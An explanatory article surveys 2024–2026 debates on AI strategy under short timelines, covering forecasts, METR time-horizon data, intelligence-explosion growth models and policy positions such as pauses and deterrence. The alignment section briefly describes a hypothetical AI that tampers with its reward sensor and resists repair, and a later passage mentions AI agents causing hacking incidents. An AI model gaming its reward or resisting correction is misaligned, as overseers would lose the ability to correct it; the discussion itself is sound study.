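# AI strategy debates under short timelines, 2024 to 2026

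## What the debates were about and what had been assumed before

AI strategy under short timelines concerns what governments, companies and charities should do if AI systems will soon carry out AI research. From mid-2024, a growing number of people made plans assuming that this would happen within about five years, perhaps two or three, and that AI would then improve much faster. They disagreed about most of the implications. Some expected the US government to take over AI development, while others wanted to slow it down by agreement. A number of critics thought the premise was wrong. Most people in these debates also differed from earlier writers on AI risk in their assumptions about how much time there was and who would build the technology.

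### Terms

Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may influence humanity's long-term future, according to a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered it. Here the word means, more narrowly, reasoning about which large-scale actions now would most improve how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. For example, an engineer who tests whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack does safety research, while someone who asks whether the next ten million dollars should go to such tests, to a treaty campaign or to guarding data centres does macrostrategy. Probably only dozens of people do this full-time for AI, according to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

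Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that people who argue about timelines often have different milestones in mind. One such milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The median is the date he thinks is as likely to prove too early as too late.

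Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though authors differ on how capable it must be. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) uses a demanding definition, under which an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outperform people in fields such as law, chemistry and military planning as much as chess programs already do in chess.

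Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing better AI systems. In a simple case an AI proposes a change to a training method, writes the code, runs the experiment and decides from the result what to try next. An outside look at how far this had gone came with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. METR's researchers found that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress, at the older pace, in one year, and they attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Humans still ran the process, with AI mostly in the role of assistant, according to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

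The next step might be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and years of progress happen in much less time. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described the two opposing pressures that determine whether it happens: each improvement makes AI better at finding further improvements, but the easy ones are found first. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a successor to its best AI and, with each successor's help, the next round takes half as long. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never passes 24, so on paper any number of generations fits into two years. In practice, something would limit the speedup, such as the time an experiment needs to run. If discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better, the rounds might instead take 12 months, then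 15, then 19. There would then be no explosion, although AI would still help the company a great deal.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a system that learns to play a video game by receiving the score as a reward. A much more capable system, no longer confined to the game, could tamper with the sensor that reports the score, set it permanently to the maximum and resist anyone who tried to repair it. It would then maximize the reward its programmers specified without doing what they intended. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguished the question of whether AI systems will reliably do what we want from the question of how powerful people and institutions will react to them.

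Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who steals the files containing them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it, which is why weights come up so often in arguments about espionage.

### Earlier assumptions and what replaced them

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom calls an idea a "crucial consideration" if it would overturn our conclusions about where to direct effort, rather than slightly correct them. Several assumptions of earlier AI risk strategy were crucial in this sense, so people who dropped even one often had to rethink the whole plan.

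The most obvious change is in how soon people expected advanced AI. In May 2016 Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave a 10% or greater chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He also thought it quite plausible that it was over a hundred years away. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner 2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. These milestones differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. The change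 is also smaller than it looks, because Karnofsky's twenty years run to 2036 and he already called a window of that length urgent for a philanthropist. The biggest change is in probability, from Karnofsky's 10% or more within twenty years to Lifland and colleagues' view that their own milestone was likely before 2028.

Earlier writers also took seriously the possibility that one small group would leap ahead of everyone. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a description of this scenario by the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted it. A single AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in software architecture, and then improve very quickly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began debating Hanson in 2008, expected such a jump to take weeks or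 hours. This view assumed that software was the bottleneck. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues thought that by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be more than enough hardware to run it.

By 2024 most strategists thought progress depended on very large data centres. Aschenbrenner described company plans growing from $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones, and a scramble for power contracts and electrical transformers. Installations of that size are hard to hide. Other governments can watch them and inspectors can visit them, which makes both treaties and sabotage easier to imagine. But satellite photographs of the buildings would not show the speed-up at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model) had not caused it, and the models that helped most were ones the company had not released.

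Earlier work on AI strategy had considered governments, but they became central only in the plans of 2024 to 2026. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, writing for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI promised such large benefits and competitive advantages. They worked mainly on designing safe AI, but the same paper recommends research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race. Among the later writers, Aschenbrenner expected a US government project to build AGI. Lifland and colleagues want an international agreement, and they warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher and perhaps the weights as well. By late 2026 the US government had taken more modest steps. Donald Trump's administration had encouraged AI companies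 to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The 2010 paper is also a good source for the belief that people had to solve alignment before AI reached superintelligence. If an AI with humanlike research ability could reach superintelligence faster than anyone could develop safety measures, the measures had to exist first. They also had to be very reliable, because a self-modifying AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, and none of them could be catastrophic. Some later strategists hoped to hand much of this work to AI. OpenAI, for instance, aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind current models.

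People need to be able to trust an AI before they can rely on its safety research, and Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Much therefore depends on whether there will be a period when AI is good enough to help with alignment but still weak enough for people to check. A sudden intelligence explosion would leave little or no time for this, while a gradual one might leave a useful amount.

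The last of the older assumptions was that building a research field was the best use of money. Karnofsky argued that philanthropy is well placed to give fields and institutions steady, long-term support. He accepted that this is slow and means backing groups for their leadership and mission before they have immediate plans for impact. This is sensible when there are decades to work with, but a doctoral programme that produces its first graduates in five years is much less useful if the main decisions fall within two. The grantmaker he wrote for now has a Short Timelines Special Projects team, which 80,000 Hours lists among places to do macrostrategy.

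That does not settle how to divide the money. 80,000 Hours considers the objection that people should deal with urgent threats first and leave speculative questions for later, when AI tools might help to answer them. It replies that nobody knows which risks will turn out to be urgent and that counting on AI to automate this kind of research soon would be unwise, so some people should look further ahead. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than we may have, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

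### Who still held the older view

Byrnes still held many of the earlier assumptions, and knew that he was in a small minority. He guessed that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expected large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to come from a different kind of algorithm, one closer to the human brain.

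His main evidence is the human brain. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, and the brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet people with that one design invented farming and went to the moon. He infers that a fairly simple general learning algorithm exists and that someone may find it. He guessed that training such an AI to human level would take about one consumer gaming chip, and that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts millions of person-years in the same gap.

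If he is right, several of the older assumptions apply again. Tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, so monitoring the large data centres would help only a little. Regulators could hardly stop people from playing with toy models and publishing the results. Researchers would have to do alignment work far in advance. His timeline, however, is somewhere in between, at "probably 5–25 years".

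The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that discoveries this late are rare, but gives a few examples (wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin). The brain shows that the algorithm is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that the algorithm will be easy to find or will take little compute to run. By his own account, decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced it. METR's findings at Anthropic count somewhat against his view that language models are research tools much like earlier ones. They do not refute him, because they concern the improvement of language models, which he doubts will lead to superintelligence at all.

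### The course of events and the main positions

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, appeared in March 2025. *AI 2027* appeared in April, as did Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, and *Foom & Doom* followed in June. The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events, and a timelines update followed in April. The AI Futures Project had also published *AI 2040: Plan A* by mid-August, when the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) appeared. Autonomous AI agents caused several hacking incidents that year. On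 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown. METR's report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November and the AI Futures Project's revised forecast on 10 November. The same month, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three lectures and called for a pause, and by Thanksgiving US senators were calling for action on AI, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*.

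Out of this came five main positions:

- The US government will, and should, take charge of building AGI, much as it took charge of the atomic bomb.
- States will hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, an arrangement its proponents call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).
- Companies and governments should agree to limit the speed of frontier AI development, or to pause it.
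- Whatever the wider world does, people should prepare now for "crunch time", the short period around the automation of AI research when many decisions will fall together.
- AI is a normal technology, which will change society over decades, as electricity did, and will remain a tool that people can control.

Some of these positions are compatible. Someone can campaign for a slowdown and also prepare for crunch time in case the campaign fails. The normal technology thesis is different because it contradicts the premise that makes the others urgent. Byrnes illustrates the difference with industrial design. People who see AI as a normal technology expect humans to do a lot of work to adapt it to each new use of this kind. Most people who expect AGI from language models think AI will eventually do the adapting too.

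### Which evidence bears on which question

Anyone arguing for one of these positions has to say when AI will reach some level, how fast it will improve from there, who will respond and how, and what to do as a result. Evidence on one of these questions often doesn't help answer the next. Trend lines mainly help predict when AI will reach a given level, while formal models and observation inside companies help predict how fast it will improve afterwards. Evidence on how states and firms will respond comes from history, deterrence theory and what they have done so far. Planning analysis and the experience of groups that have already changed course help in deciding what to do.

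Two findings about AI progress can look more opposed than they are if readers confuse what each one measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks (standard tests) would suggest, and that the gap is growing. METR reports that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed. Naam measures how long a task an AI can complete, while METR estimates how quickly a company's models improve. An AI that can manage only short tasks might still speed up research a good deal if researchers give it enough of them. The findings also cover different companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR's report covers only Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted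 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The questions also affect one another. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so predicting when one will arrive also involves guessing who will respond. A forecaster could not have predicted from trends in test scores that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI would support Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would disagree.

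Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to recommend, ideally, an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Their recommendation also relies on judgements about theft by China and companies' current inability to align such a system, and on some confidence that rivals could agree to stop. METR's measurements support the forecast but have little bearing on these other premises. A reader might accept the date but reject the pause because she expects rivals to carry on regardless, or doubt the date but still want a slowdown as a precaution.

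## Trend lines: extrapolating from past AI progress

"AGI by 2027" became a serious planning assumption mostly through trend extrapolation. Forecasters measured how fast some quantity had grown over several years, assumed it would keep growing at about that rate, and judged what AI could do once the quantity reached a certain level. In 2024 Aschenbrenner extrapolated the inputs to AI training, and from 2025 METR extrapolated the length of the tasks that models can finish.

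### Counting orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner counted how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) separated OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 from its GPT-4 of 2023, and how many more the industry would add by the end of 2027. His first input was training compute, which had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, for a decade and a half. Moore's law, the steady improvement of ordinary chips, would have given only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade, so most of the growth came from companies spending more and buying specialised chips.

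His second input was algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers had improved it in image recognition by about half an order of magnitude a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

Multiplying the gains from hardware and algorithms gives the growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A 3.2-fold gain from each makes about tenfold growth a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess was about 100,000-fold, with a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The extra factor of ten roughly matches the larger of two computing clusters he considered for the end of 2027. He thought a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars was very likely and one costing over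 $100 billion was plausible.

Aschenbrenner also expected gains that he could not put on this scale, which he called "unhobbling". Until shortly before he wrote, people had used language models to answer hard maths problems without working through them first, and a person would do badly under the same restriction. Letting a model work step by step, use tools and revise its drafts brought out abilities it already had. On an early set of METR's tasks, the same GPT-4 base model went from 5% to nearly 40% success with better tools and further training. Aschenbrenner thought much longer reasoning would come next. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he equated with a few minutes of his own thinking, and that millions of tokens would equal months.

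So far this is arithmetic on published estimates, but the step from 10,000 or 100,000 times the effective compute to an "automated researcher" is a judgement. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned from that one jump that another of the same size would lead to something like an expert with a PhD. We can't infer from either growth rate how many orders of magnitude it would take to get from a model that does well in exams to one that can choose a worthwhile research question, or whether more compute would be enough. He conceded that the comparison was "difficult and flawed". It was also hard to test, because he attributed most of GPT-4's weaknesses to hobbling, so a task it failed could be treated as another fixable problem rather than as evidence against the comparison.

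### METR's time horizon

METR's measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), avoids part of this problem because it tracks what models can do instead of what goes into them. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart of these time horizons became a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

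Measuring tasks by how long they take people helps track AI progress because ordinary benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty. GPT-2 would score zero on a test that challenges current models, and nobody has written the tests that will challenge the models of 2035. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that timing people on every task lets researchers compare scores across different tests.

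METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and for tasks without reliable timings it uses experts' estimates. It then runs each model on each task six times (around eight in earlier rounds, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*) and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success. One way to write the curve is

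p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and p is one half.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish several times faster than people. The success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

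*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of METR's time horizon estimates. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. The estimates shift when METR changes its tasks. METR had earlier estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the old margins of error.

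The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date. METR's 2025 paper estimated about seven months for the period since 2019 and noted a possible speed-up from 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's larger suite gave 89 days for the period since 2024. About four months has since become a common estimate.

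A charity might want to know when AI will have a 50% chance of completing a month of skilled work. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time for 3.4 doublings | Date, counting from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 months | early 2027 |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | mid-2027 |
| 207 days (just under seven months) | about 23 months | early 2028 |

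The choice of period alone therefore moves the date by about a year. The starting point is also uncertain. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to locate its 50% point, and by 2026 it was running out of them. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the 2025 paper's authors, gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody can tell how much of the leap between the two models was real. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite, so the charity's calculation starts at the limit of the reliable data and extrapolates to ten times that limit.

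In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Forecasts based on extrapolation have sometimes been too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

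We can't tell from past progress whether a plateau is coming. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and METR points out that if you fit one, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent speed-up is not an illusion created by this easy stretch, because models had mostly crossed it earlier. The horizon took 21 months to grow tenfold from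 GPT-4 to o1, then grew eighteenfold in the next 14 months, on the harder part of the scale.

### Reliability and messy work

Most jobs require more than 50% reliability. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, the formula above gives k = 1 and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. That number is only an illustration, since METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure the 99% horizon accurately. METR replies to the reliability objection that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same. If so, requiring more reliability delays a given milestone but doesn't change the growth rate. For example, the 80% horizon would need two more doublings to go from 4 hours to 16, which would take eight months at four months per doubling.

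The mismatch between METR's tasks and ordinary work is a harder problem. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes, and Witkin adds that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges much of the point about tasks. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Its human testers also lacked the background knowledge of someone already on the project, so a "two-hour task" is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours.

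Time horizons also vary a great deal by domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels.

Data from inside companies suggests that AI handles much shorter research tasks in practice than benchmark trends imply. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, AI handles real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI. Exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, but Naam argues that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

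OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest a pace close to METR's. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents working without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points. The rise of 22 or 23 points over seven months is therefore equivalent to about two doublings of task length. This calculation is rough, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Naam could still be right about short tasks, if agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are eliminating errors on easy ones. In that case, a planner who needs an AI to be right four times out of five should use his figures, and one who can check the results and discard the failures should use OpenAI's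 figures for longer tasks.

### Limits on compute and money

Spending can't keep growing as it has. If chips improve at the old Moore's law rate, companies have to more than double their spending each year to keep compute on Aschenbrenner's trend. A $100 billion cluster would be followed by a $1 trillion one in about three years and a $10 trillion one three years later, and $10 trillion is about a third of what the United States produces in a year. Aschenbrenner acknowledged the problem in an addendum to his chapter, titled "It's this decade or bust". The limit therefore has little bearing on forecasts for 2027. It matters more to somebody who thinks AGI needs several more orders of magnitude of compute, because slower growth could mean that reaching it takes decades instead of a few years.

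A nearer limit concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The exponential growth in METR's November update doesn't settle whether the pace will slow, since growth could remain exponential with a longer doubling time.

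The time horizon leaves out the cost of running the models. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Above those budgets, a person achieved more for the same money. Only the two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real gains, of about 1% and 1.5%.

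### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every four months. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but they aren't independent, because the rule comes from the models METR had tested and both measures favour tasks with clear right answers.

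Epoch's index supports a faster trend since 2024 but gives much less support to a further speed-up in 2026, at least among released models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone can be read as showing a steady trend, apart from a step up at Mythos. The case for a new acceleration depends on unreleased models, which METR included when it estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed (interval 1.3 to 3 times).

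### How the 2024 forecast has fared

Two months after Aschenbrenner published, Trent Kannegieter set out the obstacles in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), an article in the legal and security journal Lawfare. He argued that language models matched patterns and could not reason, that good training data would run short, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He thought tools and step-by-step prompting would not help, because a model without common sense would not know which tool to use or which steps to take.

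Later results have undermined his argument about reasoning. He pointed to the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version. Longer reasoning proved as useful as Aschenbrenner had predicted, and o1 appeared six months after his essay.

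The objection about data seems partly right. Aschenbrenner called the data shortage a real risk that could stall progress, but guessed that companies would get round it. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Kannegieter also warned that much expertise, including the kind that AI researchers use, has never been written down, and that warning has held up better. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

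Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2027, so his forecast hasn't failed. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that by November 2026 Kokotajlo again expected an intelligence explosion that year. But Aschenbrenner described a system that could work alone for weeks and finish a large project. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

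## Formal models: would automated research produce an intelligence explosion?

Past trends in AI come from years when people did nearly all the research. Once AI does the research, progress will depend on whether AI researchers improve faster than discoveries get harder. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how new ideas drive growth, and most of the recent work on an intelligence explosion adapts his model to this question.

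### The growth equation

The core of the model is one equation:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, which we can think of as the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every month, so each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

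If AI does all the research, R doubles whenever A does, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The larger workforce does 2^λ times as much research per month, but the next doubling of A requires 2^β times as much, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

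Here are three cases with β = 1 and a first doubling of six months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 15% longer | about 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | about 13% shorter | about 35 months | about 46 months |
| 2 | half as long | just under 12 months | 12 months |

At r = 0.8, successive doublings take 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At r = 1.2, they take 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months, and the infinite series adds up to 6/(1 − 0.871), or about 46 months. At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is 12 months.

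### Why the series stops

At r = 2 the tenth doubling would take less than nine hours, and nobody can design, train and test a new AI system that fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that progress cannot become infinite by a fixed date if there is any lower limit on the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Infinite progress would require infinitely many generations before that date, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero, however much each generation adds.

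Ord thinks a lower limit is very likely. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better main training run takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. The quick feedback loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

An explosion could still be very fast. Suppose r = 2, each trip round the loop doubles A, and no trip can take less than a month. The first three doublings take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After two years, software would have doubled 16 times, making it about 65,000 times better. At a steady six months per doubling, it would be 16 times better. Ord finds a similar path plausible, in which growth speeds up as machines replace people, settles into a fast exponential, and levels off near some ceiling. The ceiling might be the physical limits of intelligence or something much nearer,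 such as the limits of neural networks or of the available training data.

He also questions what A measures. In many of these models, a rise in A means that more AI researchers can run on the same chips, not that they are more intelligent, so he calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But unlimited copies of a system might still do badly at work where nobody can quickly check the answers.

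### Estimates of r and the forecasts built on them

Researchers estimate r from past growth. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) collected evidence on both rates. For example, the computing power needed to run leading image-recognition programs at a given standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers in the field had doubled every 18 months (an invented figure), r would be 18/15, or 1.2. Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort and concluded that r was probably above 1.

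Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this into a forecast. Their simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking at 30 times human speed. Computing power stays fixed from then on. They ran the model many times, drawing three uncertain quantities from wide ranges:

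- The initial jump in the speed of software progress is between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8.
- The starting value of r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.
- The ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting efficiency.

They estimate about a 60% chance that AI will make at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance that it will make at least ten years' worth. For the same progress within four months, their estimates are about 40% and 10%. By a rough calculation, they give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

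Much of this comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. If r were exactly 1, an eightfold jump would still give eight years of software progress in a year, which they would count as four years of progress overall. A sceptic therefore has to argue not only that r is below 1, but also that the jump would be small or would fade quickly. The ceiling is the least certain of the three inputs. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by about four orders of magnitude before AI learned as efficiently as people do, and the rest of the range relies on a fair amount of guesswork. They have little confidence in the specific numbers.

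In September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and 18 others published a joint assessment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relied on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI. Their central estimates of r in three subfields of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

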